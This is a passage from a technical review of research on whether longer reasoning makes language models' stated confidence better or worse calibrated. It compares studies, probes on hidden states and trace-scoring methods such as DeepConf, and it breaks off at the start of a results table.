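A model that sets its own trace length writes longer traces on harder questions, where it is also less often right. An experimenter can also change trace length on a single question by setting a different reasoning budget, stopping the model early or making it continue. In this invented example, comparing traces across questions and comparing traces of different lengths on the same question give opposite results.

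| Question and trace | Length | Stated confidence | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, natural length | 1,000 tokens | 90% | 90% |
| Easy, made to continue | 2,000 tokens | 95% | 90% |
| Hard, natural length | 8,000 tokens | 60% | 50% |
| Hard, made to continue | 16,000 tokens | 75% | 50% |

Of the two natural-length traces, the longer one has much lower confidence. On each question, however, lengthening the trace raises confidence. Only the same-question comparison predicts the effect of a larger budget, which here would make the model more overconfident.

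Zeng and colleagues studied natural length on two sets of science questions. Longer traces had lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, most clearly for DeepSeek-R1. Below 10,000 tokens, ECE showed no clear trend, so confidence must have fallen about as much as accuracy. Above 10,000 tokens, ECE rose modestly for the smaller models but stayed lower for DeepSeek-R1, whose confidence fell further. This doesn't show that the extra tokens made the smaller models overconfident, because the traces above 10,000 tokens came from different questions than the shorter ones.

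Stated confidence often falls too little as questions get harder. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on five benchmarks. Across benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that stated the same high confidence on every benchmark would have a correlation of −1.

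### More effort on the same questions

Mei and colleagues also varied reasoning effort, but only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. OpenAI offers low, medium and high settings for o3-mini. The researchers estimated how many thinking tokens each setting used and gave Claude matching budgets.

They conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but on average across their benchmarks, both accuracy and calibration improved. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and cut ECE by 5.5 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen by about 5 points, and calibration improved only because accuracy rose more. On the obscure facts of SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more, so confidence must have risen too. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions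 that the models mostly got right, accuracy and ECE changed little.

The best evidence for Mei and colleagues' conclusion comes from questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals average confidence. From low to high effort, average confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Because the questions stay the same and the answers stay wrong, a changing mix of questions can't explain the rise. But they give no matching figure for questions that the models always got right, so it isn't clear whether extra effort made stated confidence any worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

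### Why facts are different

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without search. Depending on the model, they made it think longer by raising the effort setting, raising the token budget or appending "Wait" when it was about to stop.

They didn't ask for a confidence number. Instead, they told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". Answering is then a crude sign of confidence, since it means that the model's confidence has passed some threshold. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong depends on this threshold:

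$$P(\text{wrong})=P(\text{answers})\cdot P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{answers})$$

On SimpleQA, more thinking raised the share of wrong answers by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers, 95% were on questions it had declined at lower effort. GPT-5 mini's share rose by more than 15 points, but it was tested without an instruction to decline when unsure, because it declined over 80% of questions when given one.

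In two models, the share of wrong answers fell instead, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. This was mostly because the models more often declined to answer. In 93% of the cases where Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined to answer rather than giving the right one. So longer thinking changes how often a model answers, but the direction depends on the model.

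Accuracy mostly stayed flat, and Zhao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. Let $A$ be the correct answer to a question $c$, $\hat p$ the trained model and $\hat R$ its final response. A model that thinks without outside sources can only rework what training put into it, so

$$I(A;\hat R\mid c)\le I(A;\hat p\mid c)$$

The response can't carry more information about the correct answer than the model already holds. If training never included a person's birthday, a longer trace can't supply it. More computation can solve a mathematics problem, because the answer follows from the question. Missing information limits accuracy, but it doesn't determine how confidence changes. If a model is already overconfident about facts it never learned, any rise in its average confidence on them makes its calibration worse.

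The traces suggest how confidence can rise without new information. In one example, gpt-oss-20b declines to answer at low effort. At high effort, it invents supporting details as it moves from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", then gives the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias.

They also report that on SimpleQA the eventual wrong answer first appears 17% of the way through a high-effort trace, compared with 46% at low effort. But the high-effort traces are more than eight times as long, so 17% of one is probably more tokens than 46% of a low-effort trace. The lower percentage is therefore weaker evidence of early commitment than it seems.

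The effect of longer thinking depends on whether the model can search for information. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, more thinking with a search tool raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

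### Predicting how confident experts are

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) makes the most direct claim that longer thinking harms calibration. The researchers took 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose expert authors label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and had models predict them. They scored the labels from 0 (low) to 3 (very high) and compared the models' average prediction with the experts' average.

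As Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, its overconfidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. Its overconfidence also grew on a second task, from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens, when it predicted how firmly the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified substances and exposures as causing cancer. The paper doesn't make clear what these are percentages of. Even if they are percentages of the whole scale, 21.3% is less than two-thirds of the step from one label to the next.

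Overconfidence here means overestimating how sure the experts are, rather than how likely the model's own answer is to be right. A model could correctly answer "low confidence", the lowest rating on the scale, while being 95% sure that the experts chose that rating. The results show that a few hundred tokens of reasoning made Gemini overstate the strength of scientific evidence, but they can't show whether it could tell which of its own predictions were wrong.

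As the thinking budget grew, accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% without thinking to a peak of 45.0% at 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The early gain is ten more correct labels out of 300, which could easily be chance.

Some of the damage may come from too little reasoning. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 models often can't finish their reasoning within a small budget. In the climate experiment, accuracy recovered only beyond 8,192 tokens, possibly because shorter budgets interrupted the model.

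Search raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues infer that access to evidence matters more than depth of reasoning. The result may overstate the importance of access to evidence, because the reports print each label directly after its statement, so a search could find the label itself.

### Past the natural stopping point

Forcing a model to continue after it has tried to stop is a more artificial change than raising its budget, which lets it think longer if it needs to. Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improves as an ordinary trace unfolds, but appending "Wait" to finished traces did not reliably improve Brier score any further on NonambigQA. They suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its quantity.

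Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, made models think much longer, but they measured accuracy and the spread of answers, not stated confidence. Whenever a model produced its end-of-thinking marker, they replaced it with "Wait". The table gives the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Average thinking tokens | Accuracy |
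|---|---|
| 385 (natural length) | 82.2% |
| 1,100 | 87.3% |
| 15,980 | 70.3% |

They also sampled several final answers after the same trace and measured their entropy, the uncertainty that remains after the reasoning. This entropy is normally close to zero, but it rose from 0.23 at natural length to 2.79 at 6,136 tokens. If these are nats, the model went from nearly settled on one answer to as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely answers. Forcing a model to reason far past its stopping point can therefore undo the commitment to one answer that makes answer tokens look certain.

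Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the early gain in accuracy comes from this spread instead of from better reasoning. In their simplified model, answers follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_\pi^2$, and the reward is a bell curve with variance $\sigma_r^2$ whose centre lies a distance $d$ away. The expected reward is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma_r^2+\sigma_\pi^2)}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(\sigma_r^2+\sigma_\pi^2)}\right)$$

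which is highest when $\sigma_r^2+\sigma_\pi^2=d^2$. If the answers start out too narrowly spread around the wrong place, more variance helps until it reaches that value, and then it hurts. This reproduces the rise and fall, but it gives partial credit to near misses, while answers to mathematics problems are right or wrong. A simpler explanation is that the first few checks correct slips, and later ones talk the model out of correct answers.

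A well-calibrated model should state much lower confidence when its answer has become this unstable, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would. Taking a majority vote over several separate traces was a better use of the tokens. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, voting raised accuracy on GSM8K by 10.1%, while forced continuation lowered it by 11.8 points.

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose that calibration error falls and then rises as the reasoning budget grows. But they used only 47 questions, and their results don't follow that pattern.

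### Having a second copy check the trace

Mei and colleagues gave a trace, along with the question and the answer, to a fresh copy of the same model and asked for a new confidence, without extending the trace. The answer stayed fixed, so any change in ECE came from the confidence alone. They tried three prompts: a neutral request to think about the trace, a request to find flaws in it, and a request to find flaws with the original confidence hidden.

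On average across the models, the neutral prompt made ECE slightly worse, and the two critical prompts improved it, especially on SimpleQA. The improvement came from DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

Asking for flaws might simply lower every stated confidence, which would improve calibration wherever a model is overconfident. On StrategyQA, where the models were more often right, the prompt that hid the original confidence made average ECE slightly worse. The copy's confidence would have to fall more for wrong answers than for right ones to show that it had recognised particular mistakes, and ECE doesn't measure that difference.

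### When there are several answers to find

Longer thinking can also lower confidence. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems that ask for every solution. In one example, the model is given ten numbers and must find all the subsets that add up to 62, of which there are five. Another kind of task is to list every timetable that avoids clashes between courses, rooms and teachers.

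The researchers compared stated confidence with recall, the share of all correct solutions that the model found. If a model lists two of the five correct subsets and states 90% confidence, its recall is 40% and the gap between confidence and recall is 50 percentage points.

The comparison of short and long reasoning covered three pairs: Qwen3-8B with thinking off and on, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. With short reasoning, every model had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 78%. Long reasoning cut ECE by at least 18 points in each pair. It fell below 10% for o4-mini but stayed above 56% for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1. On timetabling, Qwen3-8B with thinking on found only 10% of the solutions and had an ECE of 77%, so its average confidence must have been about 87%.

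The prompt's wording, confidence "in the proposed answer", could mean confidence that the listed solutions are valid. But only 55% of the solutions Qwen3-8B listed were valid, so it was overconfident on that reading too.

Guan and colleagues also found that longer traces go with lower confidence. Harder problems could cause both, so the correlation alone can't support their conclusion that longer reasoning makes models more cautious. A second experiment supports it better. They stopped long traces after set numbers of rounds of reflection and asked for the answer and the confidence at each point. With more reflection, recall rose and confidence fell. This may be because each new solution is evidence that the earlier list was incomplete, which is evidence a model doesn't get when thinking about an obscure birthday.

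### Sorting the results

The table covers the experiments that varied the amount of thinking and measured confidence or willingness to answer.

| Experiment | Task | Change in thinking | What confidence refers to | Effect of more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues, cut traces | Trivia and similar facts | From no trace to the natural end | The model's own answer | Better calibrated |
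| Yoon and colleagues, "Wait" | Similar facts | Past the natural end | The model's own answer | No reliable gain |
| Mei and colleagues | Graduate-level science | Low to high effort | The model's own answer | Better calibrated, as accuracy rises |
| Mei and colleagues | Obscure facts | Low to high effort | The model's own answer | Worse calibrated |
| Zhao and colleagues | Obscure facts | More effort or budget, or past the natural end | Willingness to answer | Often more wrong answers, fewer in two models |
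| Lacombe and colleagues | Climate and cancer statements | From none to a few hundred tokens | The experts' rating | More overstated |
| Guan and colleagues | Finding every solution | From early to later stops | Completeness of the list | Less overconfident |

The results on factual questions conflict less than they appear to. Yoon and colleagues' baseline was no reasoning, while Mei and colleagues' lowest setting already included some. Yoon's questions were also easier, so reasoning could help the models separate what they remembered from what they were guessing. In Mei's study, every model got less than 40% of SimpleQA right.

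When a model answers from memory, a higher effort setting is therefore a poor reason to trust its stated confidence more. It is a better reason on mathematics and science problems, provided the extra effort makes the model right more often. Most of these experiments measured calibration or counted errors, so they don't show whether longer thinking makes stated confidence better or worse at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

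## What does the stated number reflect, and do hidden states hold more?

A reasoning model's stated confidence seems to depend mainly on the doubts expressed in its trace and on how readily the model commits to its answer. At least on factual questions, the model's hidden states after the trace carry more information than the stated number about whether the answer is right. It is less clear how much of that information was there before the model started reasoning.

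The stated number and the answer token both come after the same trace, which probably makes both easy to predict. But people use the probability of the answer token and the value of the stated number, so only the first ends up near 1. Suppose a trace ends with "it must be Cleisthenes, though Pericles is possible". The model might then write "Cleisthenes" with probability 0.99 and, after it, "80%" with probability 0.99. The stated confidence is still 80%, however predictable that number was.

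*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares both signals on the same answers from two reasoning models, which most studies do not do. Its answer-token score is the average probability of the answer's tokens.

| Model and questions | ECE, stated | ECE, answer tokens | AUROC, stated | AUROC, answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.825 | 0.636 |
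| Qwen3-14B, three other factual sets | 0.542 | 0.695 | 0.715 | 0.586 |
| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.247 | 0.302 | 0.669 | 0.569 |
| Ministral-3-8B, three other factual sets | 0.634 | 0.753 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

Stated confidence is better on both measures in every row, though still far too high on the harder questions. Its advantage may be smaller on multiple-choice questions. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the two signals in seven combinations of reasoning model and benchmark, six of them multiple-choice, and stated confidence had the higher AUROC in only four of the seven.

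### Is the number a summary of the trace?

Podolak and Verma (2025) argue in *Read Your Own Mind* that a model has no reliable internal sense of uncertainty to report. In their view, it can give a useful confidence number only by summarizing alternative answers that have already appeared in its reasoning trace.

They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 270 open questions from five datasets, about half factual and half mathematical, and fixed the reasoning budgets as Jurayj and colleagues did. Without a reasoning trace, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.56, barely better than chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, it rose to 0.80, while accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones, so the model was still badly overconfident when wrong.

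The results on factual questions support their view best. With about 220 tokens of reasoning, AUROC on those questions rose from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy barely changed, so the improvement can't come from the model getting more answers right.

Podolak and Verma also compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, which measures the spread of meanings across sampled answers. They had the model answer each question ten times without reasoning, grouped answers with the same meaning, and computed the entropy of the group sizes. For example, seven answers of Cleisthenes, two of Pericles and one of Solon give 1.16 bits, while ten identical answers give 0. Ten short answers use about as many tokens as one answer after a short trace, so the two methods can be compared at nearly equal compute.

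| Questions | Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Factual | Stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Factual | Semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematical | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematical | Stated confidence after reasoning | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
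| Mathematical | Semantic entropy | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

They conclude that how well a confidence score works depends on how many tokens the model spends exploring possible answers, not on the method that turns them into a score. The results on factual questions fit this, since stated confidence and semantic entropy perform similarly there. On mathematics, stated confidence needed about 3,500 tokens to come near semantic entropy, but the two methods were scoring different answers. Only a quarter of the answers given without reasoning were right, and a model that guesses at a calculation will often guess differently each time, which makes those errors easy to detect with semantic entropy.

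If the stated number only summarises the trace, another reader should be able to work it out from the trace. Podolak and Verma had GPT-4o-mini read traces of about 3,400 tokens, list the candidate answers and predict which one the model that wrote them would give. The entropy of that prediction, used as the reader's uncertainty, had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the model's stated confidence.

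This is weaker evidence than the near-tie suggests. Two scores can have the same AUROC while identifying different errors, and the rank correlation between these two was only 0.57. GPT-4o-mini was also instructed to add the correct answer when listing candidates, even if the trace never mentioned it. This could add a strong alternative to the list when the model was wrong but not when it was right. GPT-4o-mini may also have known some of the answers itself.

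The model was also instructed to keep re-evaluating its confidence while reasoning. In one trace, it wrote that it was "pretty confident" before stating 95%. The reader could have relied on such remarks instead of weighing the alternatives, and the model may simply have converted them to a number.

The wording of a reasoning trace seems to affect confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) changed confidence-related expressions in models' reasoning and found that differences in length didn't explain the changes in confidence. Yoon and colleagues' editing experiment also suggested that stated confidence follows the tone of the trace, even where tone is only weakly related to correctness.

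However, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) suggests that both reasoning and non-reasoning models form a representation of their confidence while they give the answer, then retrieve it when someone asks for a rating. This representation forms after the reasoning trace, so it could still be a summary of that trace.

### What does a probe find after the trace?

Xi and colleagues tested whether the model's activations hold a better estimate than the one it states. They read the hidden state $h$ at the last token before the answer, when the trace is complete, and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the answer would be right:

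$$p=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $w$ and $b$ are learned from about 10,000 graded TriviaQA answers. The probe was then tested on 1,000 new questions from each of four factual datasets, with ten traces per question. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
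| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.63 | 0.704 |

The probe also beat stated confidence on every dataset for Ministral-3-8B. The comparison slightly favors the probe, because it was trained on thousands of graded answers and the model was given none. Xi and colleagues therefore used graded TriviaQA answers to rescale the stated numbers, which cut the ECE on TriviaQA to 0.013, slightly better than the probe's. But on the other three datasets, the rescaled numbers had an average ECE of 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe. Rescaling also can't improve how well the stated numbers rank answers, and the probe ranks them clearly better.

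The probe has a low ECE on SimpleQA-Verified, a checked version of SimpleQA, but most of its advantage over the stated number there comes from being much less confident overall. Its confidence averages roughly 14%, compared with about 73% for the stated number. Its Brier score of 0.076 is worse than the score of about 0.062 from giving every answer a confidence of 6.6%, the overall accuracy, though nobody would know that accuracy in advance. The probe's AUROC shows that it does separate some right answers from wrong ones.

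The probe is also much better at telling which questions the model can answer than which of the model's answers to a single question are right. The AUROC values in the table pool all the questions, so a probe can raise its AUROC by giving easy questions higher scores than hard ones. When Xi and colleagues compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B.

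This makes the probe a poor way to choose between conflicting answers. When Qwen3-14B answered each TriviaQA question 32 times, the answer the probe scored highest was right 77.8% of the time, and the most common answer was right 77.1% of the time. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9% of the questions. The probe also misses confident misconceptions. On multiple-choice questions where the model chose the same wrong option however the options were ordered, the probe's average confidence was still 0.67.

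In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied five R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B and found a similar signal in mathematics and logic. A long trace often reaches several provisional answers, so they split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". They then trained a small neural network to predict whether each provisional answer was right from the hidden state at the end of its part of the trace.

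The probes were mostly well calibrated on the kind of problem they were trained on, with an ECE below 0.10 in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. They were less reliable on other problems. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on the MATH dataset had an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.03 on new problems from the same dataset. On the harder AIME problems, its AUROC fell to 0.76 and its ECE rose to 0.28. A probe trained on grade-school mathematics had an AUROC of only 0.56 on logic problems. Xi and colleagues' trivia probe still ranked answers usefully on MATH-500, but its probabilities were also inaccurate there.

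The signal appears before the model writes a provisional answer. Zhang and colleagues' probe classified 79% of answers correctly at the end of a part of the trace, and about 65% when only a tenth of that part was written. But the model had already written the earlier parts by then, so this doesn't show that the signal was present before reasoning began.

They also found that the same method worked much less well on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length. They suggest that training on long traces strengthens a model's ability to check itself. But the two models gave different answers, and the probe for the reasoning model had far more written work to draw on.

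### Does the number show willingness to commit?

Kumaran proposes that stated confidence is more a sign of whether the model will stand by its answer than an estimate of correctness. In the experiment, a model answers a question and states its confidence. It then sees its answer again and decides whether to submit it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". The model isn't told about this decision before it states its confidence.

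Kumaran measures how much better the number predicts the decision than it predicts correctness:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{decision}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

This gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of four reasoning models and four benchmarks, with a median of 0.16. It was about zero for answer-token probabilities, where those were available. Four models that weren't reasoning had a similar median gap, 0.13. Qwen3-235B appears in both groups, with thinking on and off, so long reasoning doesn't introduce the tendency to commit.

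A gap like this can arise even if the stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model states 90% for half its answers and 60% for the rest, is right exactly that often, and submits only the answers at 90%. Its confidence perfectly predicts which answers it submits, with an AUROC of 1. Because some answers at 90% are wrong and many at 60% are right, its AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, which leaves a gap of 0.30.

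Kumaran recognises this problem and tries to rule it out by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities can predict. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). According to Kumaran, if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would predict neither.

That is true only if the noise affects the number and not the decision. A model might misjudge an answer and rely on the same misjudgement both when it states the number and when it decides. The remainder would then predict the decision but not correctness, as Kumaran found. So the results don't clearly separate willingness to commit from a mistaken estimate that the model acts on.

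The test is weaker still for reasoning models, because their token probabilities are close to 1 and indicate little about the evidence for an answer. Kumaran also showed these models their reasoning trace both when asking for confidence and when asking for a decision. Doubts in the trace could therefore have lowered the stated confidence and influenced the decision, as Podolak and Verma's account would predict.

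When a model has stated high confidence, its decision to submit an answer is little further evidence that the answer is right, because high confidence and submission tend to occur together whether or not it is. Submitting an answer also differs from committing to one during the trace. In reasoning models, *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between stated confidence and whether the model had committed to an answer.

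### Are accuracy and stated confidence separate inside the model?

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one linear probe on a model's activations to predict how often it answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The two directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

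The paper concludes that the model has the information it needs but doesn't use it when it writes its stated confidence. The result covers only Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, none of which is a reasoning model, and the probes read the activations before the model had written anything.

Nearly orthogonal directions also don't mean that the two signals are unrelated. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to a right angle. And if $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the outputs of probes with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ is

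$$\frac{w_1^{\top}\Sigma w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^{\top}\Sigma w_1)(w_2^{\top}\Sigma w_2)}}$$

which equals the cosine similarity only in special cases, such as when the activations are uncorrelated and equally variable. Imagine that one probe reads only the first activation and the other only the second. Their weights are exactly orthogonal. But if those two activations have a correlation of 0.8, so do the outputs of the probes.

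An intervention gives better evidence that the direction for stated confidence affects the number the model states. Miao and Ungar computed such a direction from the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence cases, then added it to the model's activations. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, this raised average stated confidence from 45% to 86%, and subtracting the direction lowered the average to 18%. Stated confidence can therefore change a lot while the questions stay the same.

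Miao and Ungar also report a "reasoning contamination effect". When the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it asked for both a solution and a rating, the directions opposed each other, with a similarity as low as −0.63. But Miao and Ungar took these measurements at the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned. The effect seems to come from the request to do both tasks, so it isn't evidence that a long trace worsens stated confidence.

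Kumaran found a similar separation in a larger model, Gemma 4 31B with thinking off. Just after the answer, one probe predicted the later decision to submit with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes' directions were again nearly orthogonal, but the same caution applies. The gap between the AUROCs is more informative because it doesn't depend on the angle.

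### Was the information there before the reasoning?

Xi's and Zhang's probes can't refute Podolak and Verma's claim, because the claim is about what the model has available before it reasons, and the probes read activations that the trace had already shaped. The trace could have produced the information in those activations, and the stated number could reflect only part of it.

*CALIBER* (2026) separates two quantities that help here. With $c=1$ if the answer is right, confidence before reasoning should estimate $P(c=1\mid x)$, the chance that the model will solve question $x$. Confidence afterwards should estimate $P(c=1\mid x,r,y)$, the chance that this answer $y$ is right after this trace $r$. The first is the average of the second over everything the model might write:

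$$P(c=1\mid x)=\sum_{r,y}P(r,y\mid x)\,P(c=1\mid x,r,y)$$

Every run on the same question starts from the same hidden state. A probe that reads this state gives them all the same score, so it can't distinguish right answers to that question from wrong ones. It might still identify which questions the model can answer, which is most of what Xi and colleagues' probe does after the trace.

If a probe before the trace ranks questions nearly as well as one after it, the model already had most of the information, and reasoning mainly helped it express that information as a number. If the earlier probe does no better than chance, the information came from the reasoning. Several teams have run such a probe, mostly on mathematics and code.

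In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) took the hidden state of gpt-oss-20b just before it started to write and used it to predict whether the most common of five answers to a mathematics problem would be right.

| Reasoning effort | Questions answered correctly | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, words in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
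| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The model therefore has some information about its chances before it reasons, but much of that may just reflect how hard the question looks. A simple classifier based only on the question's words came within 0.10 AUROC of the probe at every effort level. The probe also got worse as the model reasoned more, which makes sense if success then depends more on the reasoning itself. At high effort, a small neural network did better than the linear probe, with an AUROC of 0.76, so some of the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

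In the same study, a linear probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller relative of Podolak and Verma's model, had an AUROC of 0.81 on programming problems. Podolak and Verma's claim that no uncertainty information is available before reasoning therefore looks too strong. They showed only that their model couldn't express that information as a useful number without a reasoning trace.

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reports what looks like an even earlier signal in Qwen3-8B. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted success on MATH problems with an AUROC of 0.84. But the dataset deliberately mixed easy and hard problems, and within each group the AUROC was lower, at 0.77 and 0.72. David also limited outputs to 512 tokens, far less than this model normally needs for hard problems, so the probe may partly have predicted which problems the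 model could finish within that limit.

*Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing the same traces before and after. The study used Llama-3.1-8B, which writes a short chain of thought but isn't a reasoning model, and balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time.

| Problems | Probe before the first token | Probe after the full trace |
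|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra, multiple-choice) | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| Chinese school mathematics | 69.1% | 70.9% |

The trace added almost nothing to the probe's accuracy on two of the three datasets. A long trace might add more.

Results conflict on how well hidden states predict, before a model answers a factual question, whether it will be right. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the state after the question and before the answer, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted success on trivia and other knowledge questions better than the confidence the models stated in advance. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the best probe beat stated confidence on factual questions by 0.11 in AUROC before the answer and 0.10 after it.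 But Kumaran's probe on Gemma 4 was close to chance before the answer, at 0.53. Kumaran had converted the questions to four-option multiple choice, so lucky guesses may have hidden some of the signal.

None of these studies settles the matter for factual questions put to a reasoning model, where Podolak and Verma's case is strongest. Settling it would require testing probes before and after the same long traces, on the same answers, and measuring the confidence the model states with and without its trace.

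## Do token probabilities and length along the trace predict correctness?

Token probabilities and trace length both predict correctness moderately well, but they provide some of the same information. After long reasoning, most of the uncertainty about a model's answer comes from which trace it happened to write, so token probabilities within the trace may reveal uncertainty that the answer token's probability does not. However, scores built on these probabilities also tend to change with trace length, and length alone often predicts correctness about as well.

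### How DeepConf scores a trace

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced DeepConf, a method for picking out the more reliable traces when a model has written many for the same question. It starts with a confidence value for every token. At position $i$, it takes the $k$ most likely next tokens (later studies use $k=20$) and averages their negative log-probabilities:

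$$C_i=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

A high value means high confidence because, when one token has nearly all the probability, the others on the list have tiny probabilities, and their large negative logarithms dominate the average. With $k=3$, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a confidence of 3.1, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.1.

Single tokens fluctuate a lot, so DeepConf averages over a sliding window $G_i$ of the most recent tokens, 2,048 of them in the main experiments:

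$$C_{G_i}=\frac{1}{|G_i|}\sum_{t\in G_i}C_t$$

The lowest-window score of a trace is the smallest of these averages. A less extreme version averages the lowest 10% of windows. The tail score averages only the last 2,048 tokens.

Here are two invented traces of nine tokens each, scored with windows of three tokens. The last token of each trace is the answer and has a probability above 0.99.

| Trace | Token confidences | Average | Lowest window | Tail |
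|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 15, 14, 16, 6, 5, 7, 14, 16, 18 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| Steady | 12, 13, 12, 12, 13, 12, 12, 13, 12 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.3 |

The lowest window reveals the weak passage in the middle of the wavering trace, which the answer token and the overall average both miss. The tail score ranks the wavering trace higher because that trace recovered before the end, so which trace to trust can depend on the score used.

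For each problem, DeepConf can keep the 10% of traces with the highest scores and choose the answer by a vote weighted by confidence. The table shows some of the results from 2025, with 512 traces per problem. HMMT is a mathematics competition like AIME, with 30 problems in each set. DeepSeek-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and benchmark | Single trace | Vote of all traces | Top 10% by lowest windows | Top 10% by tail |
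|---|---|---|---|---|
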